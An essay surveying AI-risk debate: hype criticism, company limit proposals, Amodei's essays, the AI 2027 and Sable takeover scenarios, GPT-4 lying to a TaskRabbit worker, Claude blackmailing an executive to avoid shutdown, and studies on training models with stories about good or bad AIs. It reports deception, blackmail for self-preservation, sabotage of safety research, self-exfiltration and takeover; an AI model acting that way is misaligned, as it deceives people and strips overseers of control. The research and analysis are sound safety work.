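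Coxon's resignation is strong evidence that he was sincere, but much weaker evidence about the sincerity of the executives he left behind. He resigned because he thought they were acting irresponsibly. The reply therefore answers the charge of lying for people like Coxon and Hinton, but it does not explain why their colleagues continue to build something they say could kill everyone. Coxon's explanation, that they feel trapped in a race, is plausible but does not excuse them.

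### Who should count as an expert

The subheading of Ball's article in *Prospect* calls the danger "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". This is historically wrong, because Turing and Wiener described machines getting beyond human control before there was an AI industry. Ball himself mentions Bostrom and Stephen Hawking, neither of whom ran an AI company. Many of the people who signed the 2023 statement were academics, including Bengio as well as Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI. They were not all selling a product, though they may have had other reasons to exaggerate, such as attention or research money.

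Agreement from outsiders does not resolve Ball's complaint about expertise, though. Hinton is an expert on neural networks, but his research does not cover other subjects that matter for judging whether AI could kill everyone, such as how quickly a government would notice an attack or how many people could survive without electricity. The signatories who study pandemics and nuclear technology know more about disasters but less about AI. Journalists could help by asking anyone who gives a number to explain the steps behind it.

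Ball writes that Hubinger's estimate seemed "plucked out of thin air", and that this is not how probabilities work. People do have to estimate the chances of events that have never happened, as insurers did before the first commercial satellites, but insurers can be asked for their reasons. Sceptics should be held to the same standard, since Ball's headline, that people will not die from AI, is also a forecast. In a VentureBeat article illustrated with an AI-generated picture of a robot staring at knives, Franzen argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it. He gives little reason to think that intelligence brings kindness, and Altman's comparison with washing bacteria off your hands was a warning against that assumption.

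It is harder to test whether old stories made the public receptive. In Bingaman and colleagues' experiment, a picture of Skynet made no significant difference by itself, but the participants had grown up with such pictures. Ball asks why Coxon's posts had such an effect when their claims were old. The stories were old too, so they cannot explain the timing. The timing is better explained by growing unease about AI, as Ball suggests, and by OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements that summer that their models had broken out of tests. Stories may still have affected how people pictured the danger once they were paying attention.

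### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

Researchers have tested Bender's charge of distraction more directly than other parts of the hype criticism. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, makes a milder version of the charge, arguing that claims about extinction may create a smokescreen for real dangers even if nobody intends this.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, headlines about its immediate effects on society, such as discrimination and misinformation, or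 headlines about its benefits. They then asked how concerned participants were about various dangers.

People who read about catastrophe became more concerned about it, but no less concerned about present harms. In all three experiments, people worried much more about immediate dangers than about extinction. Quinnipiac's poll found a similar result more than a year later, after far more publicity than a few headlines provide.

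This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that a new fear pushes out an old one. It does not answer the version of the charge that concerns institutions. A survey respondent can call every danger serious, but a newspaper has only one front page and a congressional committee can hold only so many hearings. If extinction takes up most of that space and time, copyright and fraud may get less attention even though the public cares about them as much as before.

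To test the critics' claim, researchers would have to count hearings, grants and articles before and after a burst of warnings. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI is one piece of evidence against the claim, because it came five months after the extinction statement and covered privacy, civil rights and workers as well as dangerous models. But a single order is weak evidence, and civil rights groups had pressed the White House hard to include their concerns.

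### Altman and Brockman's proposal for limits

By mid-September 2026 Amodei had called for the leading companies to slow down together, and Altman and Hassabis had endorsed the idea. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman suggested more specifically that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that these limits change over time. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing a limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

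OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. At one in two, its perplexity is 2. More exactly, perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next. Lower scores mean better predictions, so a limit would be a score that no company could go below without showing its safeguards.

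Perplexity takes little computing power to calculate and has fallen steadily as models have improved. But it cannot show when a model passes the human level in general, because in 2022 even fairly small language models were already better than people at predicting the next word. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic raised further objections on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. A company could then make a model much better at hacking while keeping its perplexity within the limit.

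The proposal is a useful test of hype criticism because the companies closest to a limit would have to stop first, while their competitors caught up. A company that only wanted to advertise its power would have little reason to accept that. Vance's suspicion of a Trojan horse would be reasonable if the safeguards were instead so expensive that only the richest companies could afford them. So far, Altman and Brockman have only made a proposal. If OpenAI ever stops at a limit when a rival is close behind, that will be better evidence of their sincerity.

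It also contradicts the premise of Altman's argument for starting OpenAI, which was that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI. An agreed limit makes sense only if companies can choose to wait. Coxon thought American companies could wait, but he did not think anybody was on track to prevent a global race.

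## 2024 to 2026: company essays, fictional scenarios and AI models trained on stories

In 2023 Dario Amodei signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which did not mention AI's benefits. He published a long essay on the benefits in October 2024 and another on the dangers in January 2026. Both essays start from the same hypothetical AI system, so together they set out the dual-use framing in unusual detail for the head of an AI company.

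### Amodei on the benefits

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei avoids the term AGI because he thinks it has gathered "sci-fi baggage and hype". He writes instead about "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and could work alone for days or weeks. It would have no body but could run laboratory equipment through a computer. A company could run millions of copies, each thinking 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought in 2024 that it might exist as early as 2026.

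He argues that within five to ten years such a machine could help people defeat most diseases, lift billions out of poverty and strengthen democracy. His case is most detailed in biology, where he once worked. He estimates that the field makes about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and that these discoveries drive more than half of its progress. A small number of scientists make them, often years after they first became possible, which suggests to him that talent is in short supply. He thinks that with enough talent, the rate could rise tenfold or more. He doesn't expect everything to change immediately, because growing cells and running clinical trials take time.

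Amodei also explains why he had said so little about the benefits of AI before. He did not want to sound like a propagandist or a prophet, and he disliked the "sci-fi" tone of people who talk about uploaded minds and space travel. He thinks this tone makes readers take the claims less seriously and brings in unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable.

Yet Amodei relies on fiction and poetry himself. His title comes from Richard Brautigan's 1967 poem "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace", in which computers and animals live in harmony and people, freed from work, return to nature. His title leaves out "all watched over", the words most likely to bother a reader who worries about control.

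Amodei ends his essay with Iain M. Banks's novel *The Player of Games*. Its hero comes from the Culture, a fictional society that Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk also admire, and visits a cruel empire that chooses its ruler through a complicated game. He beats the emperor, and Amodei presents this as showing that the Culture's values are a winning strategy. But the hero wins because Banks wrote it that way, so this is close to what Yudkowsky called generalizing from fictional evidence. Amodei also argues that most people share simple intuitions about fairness and cooperation, and that these add up over time. That argument doesn't depend on the novel and can be checked against history.

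### Amodei on the dangers

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the second essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, as a sequel that Amodei wrote to jar people. The essay opens with a scene from the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer says the one question she would ask aliens is how they survived their "technological adolescence" without destroying themselves.

He then repeats his definition of powerful AI and asks what a national security adviser should fear if 50 million such geniuses appeared somewhere in the world around 2027. They might have aims of their own, or they might obey a terrorist or a dictator. Even if they were peaceful, they could put most people out of work, or change the world so fast that something else went badly wrong. He treats loss of control and misuse as separate dangers, each with its own defences.

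Amodei rejects two confident positions on loss of control. Some people think AI will simply do what its makers train it to do, but he notes that models have already deceived, cheated and blackmailed in tests. Others think training will inevitably produce a machine that seeks power. He calls this a vague argument mistaken for proof, because it assumes a machine with a single narrow goal, whereas real models pick up many humanlike characters from the text they learn from. He thinks some of those characters could be dangerous, and that "we don't need a specific narrow story for how it happens".

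He again criticises science-fiction language, which he thinks helped cause a backlash against warnings about AI in 2023 and 2024. But he heads the section on loss of control with HAL's line "I'm sorry, Dave", and cites the novel *Ender's Game* when he suggests that an AI might kill people because it believed it was playing a video game. His argument doesn't depend on these references. Bill Joy's non-fiction essay seems to have influenced him more. He read it when it came out in 2000 and says it had a profound impact on him, though he rejects Joy's proposal to give up whole areas of research.

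In January Amodei also called stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would continue developing it. He proposed keeping advanced chips from those countries, which would give democracies a lead of a few years that they could use to work on safety. By September he was asking the leading companies to slow down together.

### *AI 2027*

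A few forecasters have written out one specific story, which Amodei thought unnecessary. The best known is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. Its main authors were Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the forecasters Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. Romeo Dean, a student, worked on computing power and security, and Scott Alexander, the blogger who had criticised OpenAI's openness in 2015, rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

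In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. China steals the company's model early in 2027, which makes the race closer. OpenBrain's AI then improves itself until it outperforms people at every intellectual task. Staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, somebody leaks a memo to *The New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

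The story has two endings. If the committee votes to race on, the AI designs a successor loyal to it, spreads through the government and builds robots that build more robots. It also makes a treaty with China's AI, which is secretly misaligned too. In 2030, when it no longer needs people, it kills nearly all of them with a biological weapon. If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain switches to a safer design with only a few months to test it, and the design happens to work.

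*AI 2027* is written as a story partly because its authors find most claims about the future too vague to check. Specific predictions let people see later who was right, and writing a whole sequence of events exposes questions that a general argument can skip. For example, Lifland explains in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that they tried to write a happy ending in which solving alignment took much longer than a few months, but could not find a believable way for governments to allow the delay. Exposing such problems is a benefit of the method, although the result depends on what five people found believable.

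They also used a scenario to attract readers. Lifland says that one feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument and is easier to finish. In an interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo complained that very few people were thinking about superintelligence through "actual concrete stories". Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat in 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, although in September 2026 he was still arguing against a slowdown.

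### Why detail makes a story less probable

Specific details make a scenario feel more real but less likely to come true, as Lifland accepts. He says the authors forced themselves to name the AI's exact goals, and he would give those goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

Each added detail makes the whole story less probable. If superintelligence has a 40% chance of arriving around the date in the story, and a 50% chance of being misaligned if it does, the probability of both is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. In the story, China has also stolen the model (50%), the committee votes to race (60%), the AI has specific goals (15%) and it kills people with a biological weapon (40%). If each of these percentages is conditional on everything before it, the probability of all six is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.0036, or about 1 in 280. All the input figures are invented except the 15% for the AI's goals.

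Readers may still find the longer story more likely because each detail gives a cause for the next, as experts at the 1982 forecasting congress did when a scenario included an invasion of Poland. In *AI 2027*, China's theft of the model explains why a frightened committee would vote to keep going.

The chance of extinction could still be higher than 1 in 280, because everyone might also die if the AI had other goals or used another weapon. If 50 mutually exclusive stories ended that way, each with a 1 in 280 chance, their total probability would be about 18%. It is therefore also a mistake to dismiss the danger because *AI 2027* is far-fetched.

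Choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't avoid the difficulty either. Lifland imagines a world in which something very strange has a 3% chance of happening each month. The safest prediction for any single month is that nothing strange happens, but the chance of 24 such months in a row is about 48% (0.97^24), so a two-year story without any surprises would probably be wrong. He thinks *AI 2027* should perhaps have included more strange events, though critics would then have mocked each one.

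The date in the title of AI 2027 has caused the most trouble. A story has to happen in a particular year, and readers understandably took that year as the forecast. In November 2025 the authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned against fictional evidence for two decades, included a story of this kind in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares. In the story, a company called Galvanic sets an AI called Sable to work on hard mathematical problems. Sable reasons in a form people can't read. It gets copies of itself out of the company, earns money and recruits human helpers, and later releases an engineered virus that gives people cancer. The survivors need AI to find treatments, so they give it more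 and more computing power, and humanity eventually dies out.

Yudkowsky and Soares tell readers that real events would differ from the story of Sable. They think it is easy to predict that humanity would lose to a superintelligence but hard to predict how, just as a beginner playing a strong chess program can be sure of losing without being able to predict a single move. On this view, Sable's plan is one possible way humanity could lose, included to help readers imagine that outcome.

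This is consistent with Yudkowsky's earlier warning, since he never objected to fiction as illustration. But the comparison with chess assumes that the AI is far more capable than people and is working against them, and most critics doubt at least one of these assumptions. The story can't settle those doubts, because its authors decided what Sable wanted. The book's arguments are in the earlier chapters, and a reader who is more frightened after the story may not be responding to them.

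### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

Real experiments can turn into stories as people retell them. In autumn 2024 the historian Yuval Noah Harari described one on the television programme *Morning Joe*. OpenAI had tested whether its model GPT-4 could solve a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep out robots. By Harari's account, GPT-4 failed, went to the website TaskRabbit and asked a human worker to solve it. The worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and he solved the puzzle. Harari concluded that AI could already manipulate people. One of the hosts called the example terrifying, and when Harari told it on *The Daily Show* the audience gasped.

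In *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), Amanda Gefter consults transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, which ran the experiment, and calls the story that GPT-4 hired a TaskRabbit worker "wildly misleading". GPT-4 had no web browser. A researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website, so the model neither came up with the idea of hiring someone nor searched for the worker. OpenAI's own summary in March 2023 had already omitted most of these details.

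GPT-4 did write the lie about its eyesight, however, and when the researcher prompted it to reason aloud, it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that a model would deceive a stranger to finish a task people had given it, but poor evidence that it could plan and carry out a deception by itself, which is what frightened the audience. Harari's version left out the researcher, which made GPT-4 seem to act on its own initiative, like a character in a film.

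Anthropic's best-known safety test was a fictional scenario in which its models ran a company's email system. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes how an executive named Kyle Johnson is about to shut the AI down and his emails reveal an affair. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to expose him. A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was to have results for policymakers that were "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The models did write the threats, but Anthropic chose the scenario partly for its effect on an audience, so the rate of blackmail in it is weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail someone in real use.

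### How a model could learn from stories about bad AIs

Some researchers suspect that the models in such tests were also behaving like characters from stories. To predict text well during pretraining, a language model has to learn how different kinds of people and characters behave. Developers then use further training, called post-training, to turn it into a helpful assistant. But if someone tells the model that it is an AI and puts it in a situation that post-training did not cover, it may continue the text the way similar text most often continued in its training data, which includes many stories in which an AI fights back against being shut down.

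This can happen even if the model does not believe the stories or want anything. It can also happen with nonfiction, since a safety researcher's article on why AI will probably deceive its makers describes the same behaviour, perhaps more clearly than a novel would.

Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, made this argument in a March 2025 essay and called the problem self-fulfilling misalignment. He wanted researchers to measure the effect in existing models, compare remedies in small experiments and then try the best ones at a large AI company. For example, a developer could remove the worst texts from the training data or add more about AIs that behave well. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner says the danger is still "pretty hypothetical".

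Some readers objected that *AI 2027* should not have been published because it might teach future models to rebel. The AI Futures Project replied that one more story is "a drop in the ocean" and that post-training matters much more than pretraining. It cited a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained Claude on invented documents describing how Claude often cheats on its tasks. Claude then cheated more, but nearly all the ordinary kinds of post-training the researchers tried removed most of the effect. The group also argued that if bad stories make AI worse, good ones should make it better, and that companies can filter their data far more easily than they can stop everyone from discussing the danger.

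### Training models with more and fewer texts about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of Turner's idea by comparing language models trained on different material about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than the leading commercial models, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

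Tice and colleagues trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most texts about AI, including those that mentioned fictional villains such as HAL, which removed about 9% of the documents. They trained other models on the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice. The AI always chose badly in one set of these documents and always chose well in the other. The invented documents took the form of news reports, research papers, textbook chapters, science-fiction passages and film plots.

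Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. In one question, based on a passage from *AI 2027*, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make it loyal to its developers or to itself. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions, which came from articles and similar sources, but not those in the other 1,503, which came from textbooks. The table shows how often the models chose the bad option. The last column gives the results for the article questions after post-training, with an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

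| What the model read | Article questions | Textbook questions | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Web text with most AI texts removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad-AI documents added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad-AI documents added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Good-AI documents added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The good documents had by far the largest effect, which extended to textbook questions they did not cover. Removing texts about AI also helped, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI makes models somewhat worse.

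The evidence about bad documents is less clear. Random guessing would select the bad option half the time, so a score of 51% is about the same as chance. The model that scored 74% had clearly learned bad behaviour, which post-training did not fully remove. But the model trained on bad documents throughout its training did better after post-training than the one trained on none. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that was trained on many examples of it. The AI Futures Project was therefore partly right that post-training can undo the damage, but the result depends on when the bad documents appear in training.

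These results do not show how much of the effect comes from fiction, because the filter removed news and research along with the stories, and the invented documents were also a mixture. Tice and colleagues tested hopeful fiction separately, using more than 5,000 rewritten classics, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, and nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous being with an invented name. Both did much worse than the plain documents. This may be because stories are mostly scenery and plot, and the AI in them often had only a minor part. If so, a novel about a murderous computer may also teach a model less than a short article on how AI might deceive people, but nobody has tested this.

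The experiment has other limits. The models only had to choose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well through a long task, and they were too weak for anything harder. Tice and colleagues could afford only one training run for each mixture, at about $35,000 a run, so some differences may be due to chance. Training on the good documents also lowered the models' average scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

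### Training Claude on stories

Anthropic has tried training much larger models on stories. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude had blackmailed people in the test involving the executive's affair. They considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, and concluded that it had mostly failed to prevent it. At the time, nearly all of Claude's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, whereas in the test Claude was working alone with software tools. They think Claude treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

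A related test about sabotaging cancer research supports this explanation. The model behaved considerably worse when the instructions gave the AI a name other than Claude. Safety training had apparently shaped the character called Claude more than it had shaped AI characters in general.

Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned from science fiction what to expect of AIs. The Next Web's headline left out "most likely". Nobody has trained a Claude model without science fiction to see whether it would still blackmail people, so the claim remains a reasonable guess.

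The researchers tested the remedy by training on stories, written by a model, about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Amodei compares this kind of training to a child imitating the virtues of characters in books. Many of the stories concerned ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. They described the AI's thoughts as well as its actions, and showed it setting boundaries, coping with self-criticism and staying calm. Training on such stories and a large set of documents about the constitution cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In another comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut bad behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

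This shows that stories can improve a model's behaviour in situations they do not describe, but not that bad stories caused the original problem, because a remedy can work even if its absence was not the cause. Kutasov and colleagues do not know which feature of the stories matters, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

Stories were also less efficient than the best alternative. Training Claude on examples of itself refusing to misbehave in similar tests reduced bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included its reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Conversations in which Claude advised a person with an ethical problem worked equally well with far less text. Explaining why an action is right seems to help more than showing the action. This may be why these stories did better than the ones Tice and colleagues tried, though Claude is also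 a much more capable model.

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account for the public, Claude Opus 4 committed blackmail in up to 96% of trials, and every model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a rate of zero. The results for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 deserve less credit than the later ones. Kutasov and colleagues explain that Anthropic trained both models on situations much like the test, and that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. They also warn that even the later models might act harmfully in untested situations.

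### Commissioning different fiction

Some campaigners had already set out to change stories about AI, at first for human audiences. Emilia Javorsky works at the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, she says that every early article about the institute's work on AI "had a Terminator in it". She argues that people cannot work towards a good future they have never imagined. The Budapest students' difficulty in describing one is consistent with her argument.

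The institute has run a Worldbuilding Competition, in which teams invent futures with friendly AI. In one of these futures, a central AI distributes goods fairly, and in another, people belong to digital nations without borders. The institute and the organisation Hollywood, Health & Society also set up the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest, first held in 2022, for hopeful television scripts about fair uses of AI. Drama needs something to go wrong, and the winning script is about a rare murder that shakes a town where AI serves every resident equally.

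There is no evidence yet that the contests have changed anyone's view of AI. Most effects that researchers have found from a single film or picture are small, and a prize-winning script will reach very few people if no studio makes it. A hopeful story can also mislead as easily as a frightening one. The AI that distributes goods fairly has a great deal of power, and viewers might not ask who could correct it if it made a mistake.

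Such stories may also affect how AI behaves by shaping what people expect of it. *Scientific American* describes an MIT Media Lab study in which people who expected a chatbot to be manipulative treated it with suspicion, and its replies became more hostile. Pat Pataranutaporn, one of the researchers, asks why science fiction cannot give people hope instead.

More recently, people have commissioned fiction to train AI models. Aaron Silverbook and his team at Hyperstition compiled hundreds of thousands of stories about well-behaved AIs, and Tice and colleagues used some of them in their experiments. Unlike television scripts, these stories don't have to hold an audience's attention, so any number of them can show an AI shutting down when asked, without resisting.
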